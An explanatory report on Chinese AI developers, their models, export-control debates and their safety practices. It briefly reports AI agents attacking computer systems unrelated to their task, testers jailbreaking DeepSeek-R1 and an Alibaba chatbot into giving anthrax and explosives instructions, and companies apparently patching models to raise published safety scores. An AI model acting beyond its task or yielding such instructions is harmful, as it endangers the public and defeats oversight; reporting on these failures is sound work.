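# Capabilities and safety commitments of leading Chinese AI developers

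## The companies, their models and the terms of the debate

Dozens of Chinese companies build large AI models, and the best of these models come close to the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading American developers. Of the ten most important Chinese developers, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are big internet companies supported by income from other businesses; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are startups; and Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute. Most of the ten publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify, and this has won them many users abroad. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use models from many suppliers, were Chinese in the third week of November 2026, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*,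 a Korean article on how these companies are reducing their dependence on American chips.

People who follow the ten companies disagree about whether China can and will build the world's most advanced AI, and about whether its developers take the dangers of such AI seriously.

### The developers

Alibaba sells goods online and rents out cloud computing. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, and its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips. The German magazine t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists Alibaba among the main investors in Moonshot, a competitor.

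ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot app by weekly users at the end of 2025, according to Telegraph India's *From DeepSeek to Doubao 2.0*. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that the company plans to spend up to $70 billion over three years to catch up with the top American developers. Its research arm, Seed, has about 1,000 researchers and engineers under Wu Yonghui, whom founder Zhang Yiming hired from Google DeepMind in 2025, according to *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手* on the Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網). Seed's video generator, Seedance, has reached the top of the international rankings, but its language models have not yet done so. Early in 2026 a realistic Seedance clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting went viral, and ByteDance paused the worldwide launch after Hollywood studios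 threatened to sue, as Gul (2026) recounts in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

Tencent was founded in Shenzhen in 1998 and listed in Hong Kong in 2004 (Tencent, 2025). It makes its money from the messaging services Weixin and QQ, advertising and payments. Its models are called Hunyuan, recently shortened to Hy, and the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu leads its AI platform work, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks*. Baidu, the search-engine company, makes the Ernie models. Its most powerful model at the start of 2026 was Ernie 5.0, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*.

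The startups have no older business to support them, though investors have recently given them large sums. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and took no outside money for three years. OhmyNews reports that it then raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, or some $22 billion in total. Tencent backed the October round (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai. In September its expected valuation was about $74 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*).

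Moonshot AI started in 2023 and makes the Kimi models. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026, and private investors have valued it at about $50 billion ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name the press still uses. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing unit. Z.ai raised $558 million in Hong Kong at a market value of about $7 billion. That value peaked at $137 billion after the company released GLM-5.2 in June, then dropped to roughly $80 billion by mid-August, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai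 to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. The peak was about 1,300 times the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but by July 2026 recurring revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Z.ai and raised more, $620 million. It is known for consumer apps, including Hailuo, which generates video, and Talkie, where users chat with fictional characters. StepFun, founded in 2023, makes the Step models and gets much less attention abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, publishes the Intern family of models and a good deal of safety research.

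| Developer | Home city | Main models | Weights, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen | Flagship closed since November; smaller Qwen4 versions promised as open |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Seed, Doubao, Seedance (video) | Closed, apart from Seed-OSS (2025) |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Hunyuan (Hy) | Open |
| Baidu | Beijing | Ernie | Ernie 4.5 open (2025); Ernie 5.0 closed at launch |
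| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | V and R series | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai | Beijing | GLM | Open up to GLM-5.3; GLM-5.4 promised, no date |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | M series, Hailuo (video) | Open for the M series |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Step | Open for some models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Intern | Open |

### Some terms

A model's parameters are the numerical settings it learns from data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. More parameters do not automatically make a better model, as Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* cautions, but the number gives a rough idea of how much data and compute (computing power) went into training. When a developer releases a model's weights, it puts these numbers online. CAISI's testers, for instance, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own cloud servers without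 going through Z.ai. The largest models are far too big for a home computer, so most people pay Moonshot or another host to run them.

Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", a loose use of the term because developers seldom publish the training data and the licence may carry conditions. Moonshot required large commercial users of Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model, to display the model's name prominently. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* lists the threshold as $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users.

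A developer first trains a base model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, two months after the earlier release. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with much more computing power used for post-training, according to Moonshot's statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that releases three versions in half a year may therefore have trained only one new base model in that time, or none.

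Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer might send a rival's model a million programming problems, collect the solutions and train its own model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

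An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task with many steps. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. The prototype coding agent that DeepSeek released on 31 October 2026 monitors programmers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

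Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, Alibaba designed Qwen4-Max to find and repair weaknesses in software but to withhold answers that would help a user attack it. Some safeguards are refusals that the model learns in training. Others are filters that check what users send to the service and what it sends back. These filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover an open-weight model that people download and run themselves. CAISI points out that these people can also bypass the model's trained refusals.

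### Releases since DeepSeek-R1

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| January–February 2026 | Kimi K2.5; Z.ai's GLM-5; ByteDance's Doubao 2.0; MiniMax M2.5 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a preview; Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (16 June); ByteDance's Seed 2.1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (17 July); DeepSeek V4-Flash (31 July) |
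| August 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (3 August); GLM-5.3 (14 August); preview of Tencent's Hy4 (28 August) |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (24 October) |
| Autumn 2026 | Full version of Hy4 |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (16 November); GLM-5.4 (late November) |

R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, made Chinese AI famous. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. The company had also said that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research or the purchase of the chips, but it was startlingly small compared with the billions that American companies were spending. Investors began to question that spending, and technology shares fell around the world. Gul puts the loss in American technology stocks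 at $1 trillion.

Kimi K3 caused the next big stir, eighteen months later. Moonshot released it on the day Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A woman at the company's conference booth told Samm Sacks of the think tank New America that this was "the next DeepSeek moment". Sacks described a "firestorm among U.S. policymakers" in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after the launch, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter, *AI Under Heaven—01*. Mint reported that investors worried again about how cheaply Chinese companies could produce good models.

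Share prices are a poor guide to the quality of the models, though. Z.ai's stock dropped as much as 9 per cent on the day the company announced GLM-5.3 with very strong scores, and MiniMax's fell 16 per cent, which analysts attributed to investors cashing in earlier gains.

The two November releases in the table were released without open weights. Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7 closed and opened Qwen3.8, then closed its flagship again with Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) stressed this break with earlier practice in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Z.ai says it will publish GLM-5.4's weights once it has finished hardening the model against misuse. The Spanish site Xataka was sceptical, describing safety in *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* as the official argument for what is also a way to make people pay. Both motives are plausible, and they are hard to tell apart from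 outside. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had described the same two pressures in the DigiChina forum in July, saying that bigger models need more revenue to pay for them and that more capable ones are riskier to release openly.

Several larger models are still to come. By the end of October, DeepSeek V5 had appeared only as three identifiers in the company's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026). Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which may now slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could be delayed until mid-2027. ByteDance reportedly plans to release its next video model in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

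### "Cannot" and "will not"

People often conflate two doubts about whether China will build the best AI in the world. One is that it lacks the means, such as chips, electricity, data and skilled researchers. The other is that it doesn't aim to, and might prefer to spend its resources on something else, such as factory robots. Either could be true without the other.

Whether either claim is true also depends on what "it" refers to. Chinese developers have already built advanced AI by any reasonable definition, so nobody can now maintain that China cannot or will not build it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. To build the most advanced AI in the world, a Chinese developer would have to overtake American companies that are themselves improving month by month, which GLM-5.2 did not do.

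The ranking also depends on what one measures. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will ever beat the leading American developers on everything, and expects different companies to lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video. Such leads would count as winning for some purposes, but they would do little to reassure someone worried about a single system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, which the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI).

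Gul makes a common version of the "will not" argument, that the United States is pursuing AGI while China cares more about practical uses and spreading the technology through its economy. This may be a fair description of the country as a whole, but it fits some of the companies badly, especially Alibaba, which has made AGI its primary goal.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a developer lacks means or ambition, because either will lead it to release small, cheap, efficient models. What a company does once it has more to spend is better evidence. For three years DeepSeek turned down outside money, which could have suggested modest ambition. In 2026 it raised about 150 billion yuan, and the largest share will reportedly go into its own data centre on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. This suggests that it had lacked means more than ambition. But DeepSeek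 could also use the data centre to serve its many customers. In mid-November it began capping free use of its chatbot because it did not have enough chips.

The distinction also matters for policy. American export controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips abroad, can hold back a country that is trying to build the most advanced AI, but the controls would achieve much less if China were not trying.

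## Three views on whether China can and will build the most advanced AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the US government to tighten export controls because he believes Chinese developers stay close to American ones only with the help of American chips and the outputs of American models. Other observers think China has little wish to race for AGI, or would hold its developers back if they came near it. Still others expect Chinese companies to stay within months of American ones whatever the US government does, and perhaps to pass them in some areas. Few people hold only one of these views. Gul, for instance, thinks both that China cares less about AGI and that its developers are very hard to beat.

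### Cannot: chips and borrowed answers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. A larger lead therefore gives them more time for safety. To widen it, he would keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wrote that such measures, carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5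 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). He fears that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again asked for both cooperation with China on safety and firm export controls.

Anthropic had set out the reasoning about chips more fully in May, in *2028* (2026). The paper grants that Chinese developers have world-class researchers, cheap and abundant energy, and plenty of data, but argues that they lack compute and the money to pay for it. Most past gains in AI came from using more compute, and the best chips come from the United States and its allies. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. By Anthropic's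 account, Chinese developers have stayed close despite this by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If Washington closed off all three routes, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, had told a Senate hearing the previous December that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor that the United States could control.

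Other writers have tried to quantify this dependence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American developers' lead. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes half of that gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two estimates are consistent because each further month of progress multiplies the compute needed by roughly the same factor. Sixteen is four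 times four, so if a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, a fourfold one is worth half of that.

On this reckoning, though, a constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag. Cutting China off would roughly double the lag once, after which it would stay the same. For Chinese developers to keep falling further behind, the American advantage has to keep growing. Anthropic gives two reasons why it might. One is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. The other is that AI models increasingly do AI research themselves, so whoever has the best models and the most chips to run them on will also improve fastest. The second reason matters more in the long run but is much harder to quantify.

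The strongest form of the "cannot" view, that China can't build advanced AI at all, is already wrong, because Chinese developers have built GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The weaker form is that China cannot reach the front, or cannot stay there. In Amodei's version, even this depends on the United States acting. He worries that China would overtake an America that slowed down, which he wouldn't if he thought China incapable of leading. In one of the two scenarios in its May paper, Anthropic has China about level with the United States in 2028 because Washington left the loopholes open.

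Some Chinese developers are pessimistic too. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave China a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the United States in the next three to five years. Lin, who was speaking at a summit on 10 January 2026, cited the shortage of chips and a work culture that avoids risk. Work culture is not part of Amodei's argument, and no change in export controls would remove that obstacle. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, was more hopeful in the same discussion. Tang thought the chip shortage might force Chinese developers to discover more efficient methods, and that people born in the 1990s and 2000s were more willing to take risks.

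Lin's figure is one well-placed person's judgement, from six months before Kimi K3. A one-in-five chance of overtaking is very different from "cannot", and the figure does not indicate how close China would be if it didn't overtake.

The "cannot" view needs all of the following to be true:

- Compute decides who leads. Better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of it, because finding them takes many experiments, and these need compute as well.
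- China will not make enough good chips of its own in the years that matter.
- Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and on American models' outputs.
- Washington can cut off both, and will.

The last of these currently looks the most doubtful. NDTV reports that Donald Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and that as of September the administration had not sanctioned Chinese companies for systematic distillation. The administration has reasons to be careful, because China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and American data centres contain many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV.

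The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption about "the years that matter". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 when he wrote about China in January 2025, and that Anthropic now says 2028. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies and economies. If AI takes even one decade, China has time to build the independent chip industry that the controls encourage it to build. Ding wrote this in May, and gave little weight to the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. By Amodei's account that has been happening since the summer, which weakens Ding's doubts about the pace of the technology itself. His point that armies and companies absorb new tools slowly may still hold.

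Amodei's argument also contains a tension. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them as well, and the United States would be less likely to lose its lead by pausing. ChinaTalk draws this conclusion and argues that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion, but starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

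Beijing's reply to Amodei addressed policy more than forecasts. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sputnik reports that the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told the state-run Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

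### Will not: useful products and political control

One view is that China will not build the most advanced AI because it has sensibly declined to spend enormous sums, as American companies do, on a lead that lasts a few months. A model is valuable when people use it, and a cheap model used in every factory and hospital may do more for a country than a slightly better one that few can afford.

According to the bank JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that the most capable models and the best hardware will decide the competition, while China's is increasingly betting on rapid adoption throughout its economy, with cheaper models that are "good enough". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of shortages and partly because of what Beijing wants. Neither source predicts that China would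 turn down AGI if it could have it.

Some prominent Chinese figures have also said that AGI is far off, which would be a reason not to hurry. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in November 2025 that AI would not surpass people for "a very long time". A month later Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said that parity with humans was at least 20 years away. Colville contrasts these remarks with predictions from Anthropic and OpenAI of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance helped to bring about the export controls under President Biden.

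But a company can pursue a goal it considers distant, as Alibaba does. Both remarks also date from 2025, before that year's most capable models came out.

Press coverage offers weaker evidence of Chinese leaders' views. *AI 2027*, an American forecast written as a story, describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Chinese media discussed it fairly freely despite its politically sensitive content. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests that the lack of censorship could mean that Chinese leaders did not yet see competition over AGI as a matter of national security. But the study also describes the censorship process as murky, and officials can have many reasons for not censoring an article.

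Another argument that China will not build the most advanced AI is that the Communist Party does not tolerate rivals. A system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work might become a rival, or turn a private company into one. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the *People's Daily* in January that present safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. The *People's Daily* is the Party's main newspaper, so the leadership was at least willing to let people read this.

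In 2023 Chinese regulators slowed AI companies, which held back new models for three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*. If a model could break into most computer systems, Sheehan expects officials to add hacking tests to the checks they already require, then let government bodies and critical infrastructure operators repair their systems before a slow wider release. ChinaTalk's July article of the same title describes a stricter scenario, in which the state keeps such a model inside laboratories and ministries and the public hears only rumours.

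However, these restraints all apply to *release*. A ministry could still have a model that the public cannot use, and foreign governments might find that more worrying than a model anyone can download. The Party's restraints would support the view that China "will not" build the most advanced AI only if they stopped developers from training it.

The "will not" view therefore depends on several assumptions about motives. China's leaders would have to value wide use of AI over having the most capable models, even once chips are no longer scarce. They would also have to fear losing control of a powerful system more than they fear an American one. And the companies, several of whose founders have their own ambitions, would have to go along with these priorities.

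Chan doubts that Chinese developers are frugal by choice. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that they had turned to clever engineering because they lacked chips and capital and wanted to keep pace with the Americans. If that is right, building small, cheap models is their way of racing. Other signs of ambition are more direct. American intelligence agencies concluded in March that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. In July, Tang announced a plan for AGI research to Z.ai's staff, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). "Leading AI power" could also refer to adoption, so the intelligence finding is better evidence that Beijing cares about AI leadership than that it is racing to build AGI.

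Not everyone agrees that China is especially good at putting technology to use. ChinAI notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite the presence of large providers such as Alibaba Cloud. A strategy of winning through adoption might work well in China's factories but poorly in its offices.

### Can and will: many teams and a short lag

Those who expect China to keep up tend to point to its number of capable developers. Gul counts dozens, compared with three American companies that really compete to build the best model. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. The phone maker Xiaomi reached almost a fifth of all OpenRouter traffic within a year of its first model. With so many teams, one or two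 can fail without taking China out of the competition, and a strong model can come from a company that few foreigners were watching.

OpenRouter measures popularity, and low prices explain much of that. LongCat's success shows that a newcomer can build, without Nvidia's chips, a model that programmers want to use. It is unclear whether a newcomer could build the best model in the world that way.

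Open publication should make all these teams stronger, because each can study and build on the others' models. Tang defended the practice in July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. He argued that security comes from openness, not barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). But American developers can also read what the Chinese publish, so openness does more to spread ability within China than to close the gap with the Americans. The practice is also weakening, as the November releases from Alibaba and Z.ai showed.

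According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay to work there. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which lets its developers use less energy-efficient chips.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the past four years. When the first American chip controls took effect in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. After DeepSeek-R1 was released, people put the lead at months. In July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that nobody truly knew what was going on.

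Fedasiuk's caution was sensible. That autumn 80,000 Hours still put the lag at about six and a half months. A new model can look as good as American models on the tests its developer chooses to publish but do worse on a broader set. Some people who say the gap has almost closed also have something to gain. Jensen Huang, who warned that China was "nanoseconds behind", runs Nvidia and wants to sell chips there. The *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's article, belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses.

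The "can and will" view has these premises:

- Skilled engineers can go on finding ways round a shortage of chips, or Chinese chips will improve quickly enough to end it.
- What one Chinese team learns soon reaches the others.
- Chinese developers could keep improving if the Americans managed to stop distillation.
- At least some of the strongest companies want to build the most capable models, and Beijing will let them.

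The view that China will stay a few months behind requires only that Chinese developers can copy American advances, by whatever means, about as fast as they are made. To take the lead, they would have to do things nobody has done before.

### Predictions of a Chinese Mythos

The closest thing to a test of these views is a set of predictions about when China will have a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners in April 2026 because it could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. It has become a common reference point for discussing how far China is behind.

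Tang made the most famous prediction. In June Elon Musk wrote on X that China would "probably" match Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the best model, in the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, took this to mean before the end of the year. The exchange was about Fable 5, but others, including ChinaTalk, have retold it as a prediction about Mythos. ChinaTalk adds that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, expects a Chinese Mythos-level model in February 2027.

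Sentinel, a group of forecasters, gave a 73 per cent chance that China would have a Fable-level model by March 2027. It defined that level as a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. In April, the group's average guess for when an open-weight model would reach the level of Mythos had been 15 December 2026, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. The two forecasts are hard to compare because they use different thresholds and only the April one requires open weights.

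Musk, a Chinese founder, an American think tank and a group of forecasters have different sympathies, but their predicted dates for a Chinese equal of Mythos fall within a few months of one another. An equal in December 2026 would come eight months after the original, and one in February 2027 ten months after. Either date would fit the weak claim that China follows and does not lead, so Tang could be right about the date even if Amodei is right that China is behind.

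The date when a Chinese developer reaches Mythos level would be more informative with an account of how it got there. A Mythos-level model trained on Chinese chips, after American companies had largely blocked distillation, would be strong evidence against the "cannot" view. A similar model trained on rented Nvidia chips and millions of Claude's answers would match what Amodei expects if the US government does nothing.

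### Qian on misread advantages

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in December 2026 that Americans often misread China's supposed advantages by mistaking plans for achievements, resources for abilities, and a few striking examples for the general picture. The advantages Qian questions include talent, electricity and data, and the "can and will" case relies heavily on them.

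On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out new ideas, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a mass return from the United States, but they don't conflict with what 80,000 Hours reports, because the 100 had already emigrated by 2019 and the study doesn't measure how many younger researchers now decide never to leave China.

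Qian's best point about electricity is that it is useless for AI without chips, which China is short of. Qian also notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that China generates less electricity per person than the United States. Neither fact settles much, because a data centre needs spare local capacity.

The argument about data depends on a change in how developers train models. Base models learn from text that is largely the same for everyone, and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat, which outside developers can't search and whose owners have little reason to share. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that the share will reach 55 per cent in late 2026.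 Surveillance footage and shopping records are of little help in post-training, which calls for specialised data such as expertly designed tasks. Qian describes the Chinese industry that supplies this specialised data as very young.

Qian asks whether these advantages would matter during a temporary US slowdown, which is a narrower question than whether China can ever lead. A large pool of young engineers might make little difference over one year but a great deal over ten.

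Qian does not side with Amodei either. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first and then could slow down. When asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. Qian worries that without one, "get ahead first" will remain a reason to put off regulation however large the lead becomes.

### The questions that divide them

All three camps can accept that Chinese researchers are good, that chips are scarce and that American models were ahead in late 2026. They disagree on a few factual questions.

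| Question | Favours "cannot" | Favours "will not" | Favours "can and will" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way is the lag moving? | It grows | It holds steady and developers make little effort to close it | It shrinks, or holds steady despite tighter controls |
| How much compute can Chinese developers get? | Too little, once Washington stops smuggling and foreign rental | Enough, but they use it to serve customers | Enough, from Chinese factories or from abroad |
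| How much do they owe to American models? | A great deal, and progress slows when distillation stops | Little bearing | Little, and progress continues without it |
| What do companies do with new money and chips? | Train larger models and still fall behind | Develop products and robots | Train larger models and catch up |
| What does Beijing do about very capable models? | Little bearing | Stops companies from training them | Controls their release and lets training go on |

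Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which abilities Amodei means when he warns of a Chinese lead, how large the lead would have to be and how long it would need to last. If the United States had the best model at mathematics and China had AI in more factories, defenders of "cannot" and "will not" could agree on the facts and still say that different countries had succeeded.

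Timing is harder for them to settle. If using AI to do AI research soon lets the leader pull away, a lead of a few months in 2027 or 2028 could matter more than anything China builds afterwards, and Lin's three to five years might be too long a period to ask about. Otherwise, China has time to make better chips, and a small American lead would matter much less.

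## Three views on whether Chinese developers take safety seriously

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In Chinese policy it has usually referred to public safety and social stability, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. When a Chinese company calls its chatbot safe, it may mean that the chatbot avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square, while an American reader is more likely to think of biological weapons or of AI that escapes human control.

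Some observers conclude that Chinese developers neglect catastrophic risks and only obey the censors. Others see real and growing concern, expressed mainly through the state. ChinaTalk offers a third explanation, that many people in China would like to work on AI safety but almost nobody will pay them to do it.

### Compliance with content rules

Remler (2026) gives the harshest account in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Remler sees China's AI rules as a tool of political control because they require models to reflect "socialist core values". Several developers have promised to limit the use of their models for biological weapons, but Remler says they have put few if any safeguards in place and that none of their technical papers mentions testing for biological risks.

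When Tencent and ByteDance moved to models that reason before answering, their models' refusal rate on harmful biology questions fell from over 95 per cent to under 10 per cent. It recovered only after public tests had exposed the drop. Remler infers that the companies patch each new model to improve its published scores.

The drop is good evidence that the companies either weren't checking for themselves or didn't mind what they found. The recovery is more ambiguous, because a company that fixes a fault once outsiders point it out is at least paying attention. The recovery is also evidence against Remler's claim elsewhere that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks.

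Alvin Graylin came back from the Shanghai conference with a similar impression of the companies. He and his colleagues report that developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, found the existing rules burdensome and gave little thought to loss of control. Their account rests on private conversations with unnamed people, but Graylin favours cooperation with Beijing, so hostility to China can't explain it.

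In December 2025 Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* asked why a country with so many AI rules had such weak safeguards. Testers at the China Media Project, a research group, had got instructions for making anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba chatbot in about five minutes, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Lingua Sinica argues that growth comes before safety. The central government wants AI to reach 70 per cent of the economy and society within two years, and local officials have often ignored safety rules to meet such targets.

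A simpler answer is that regulators were checking for something else. Remler reports that each generation of Chinese models has followed the Party's positions more closely. If so, their developers can change a model's behaviour when an official is going to test it.

### Concern that works through the state

Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore that follows Chinese safety work closely. He told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

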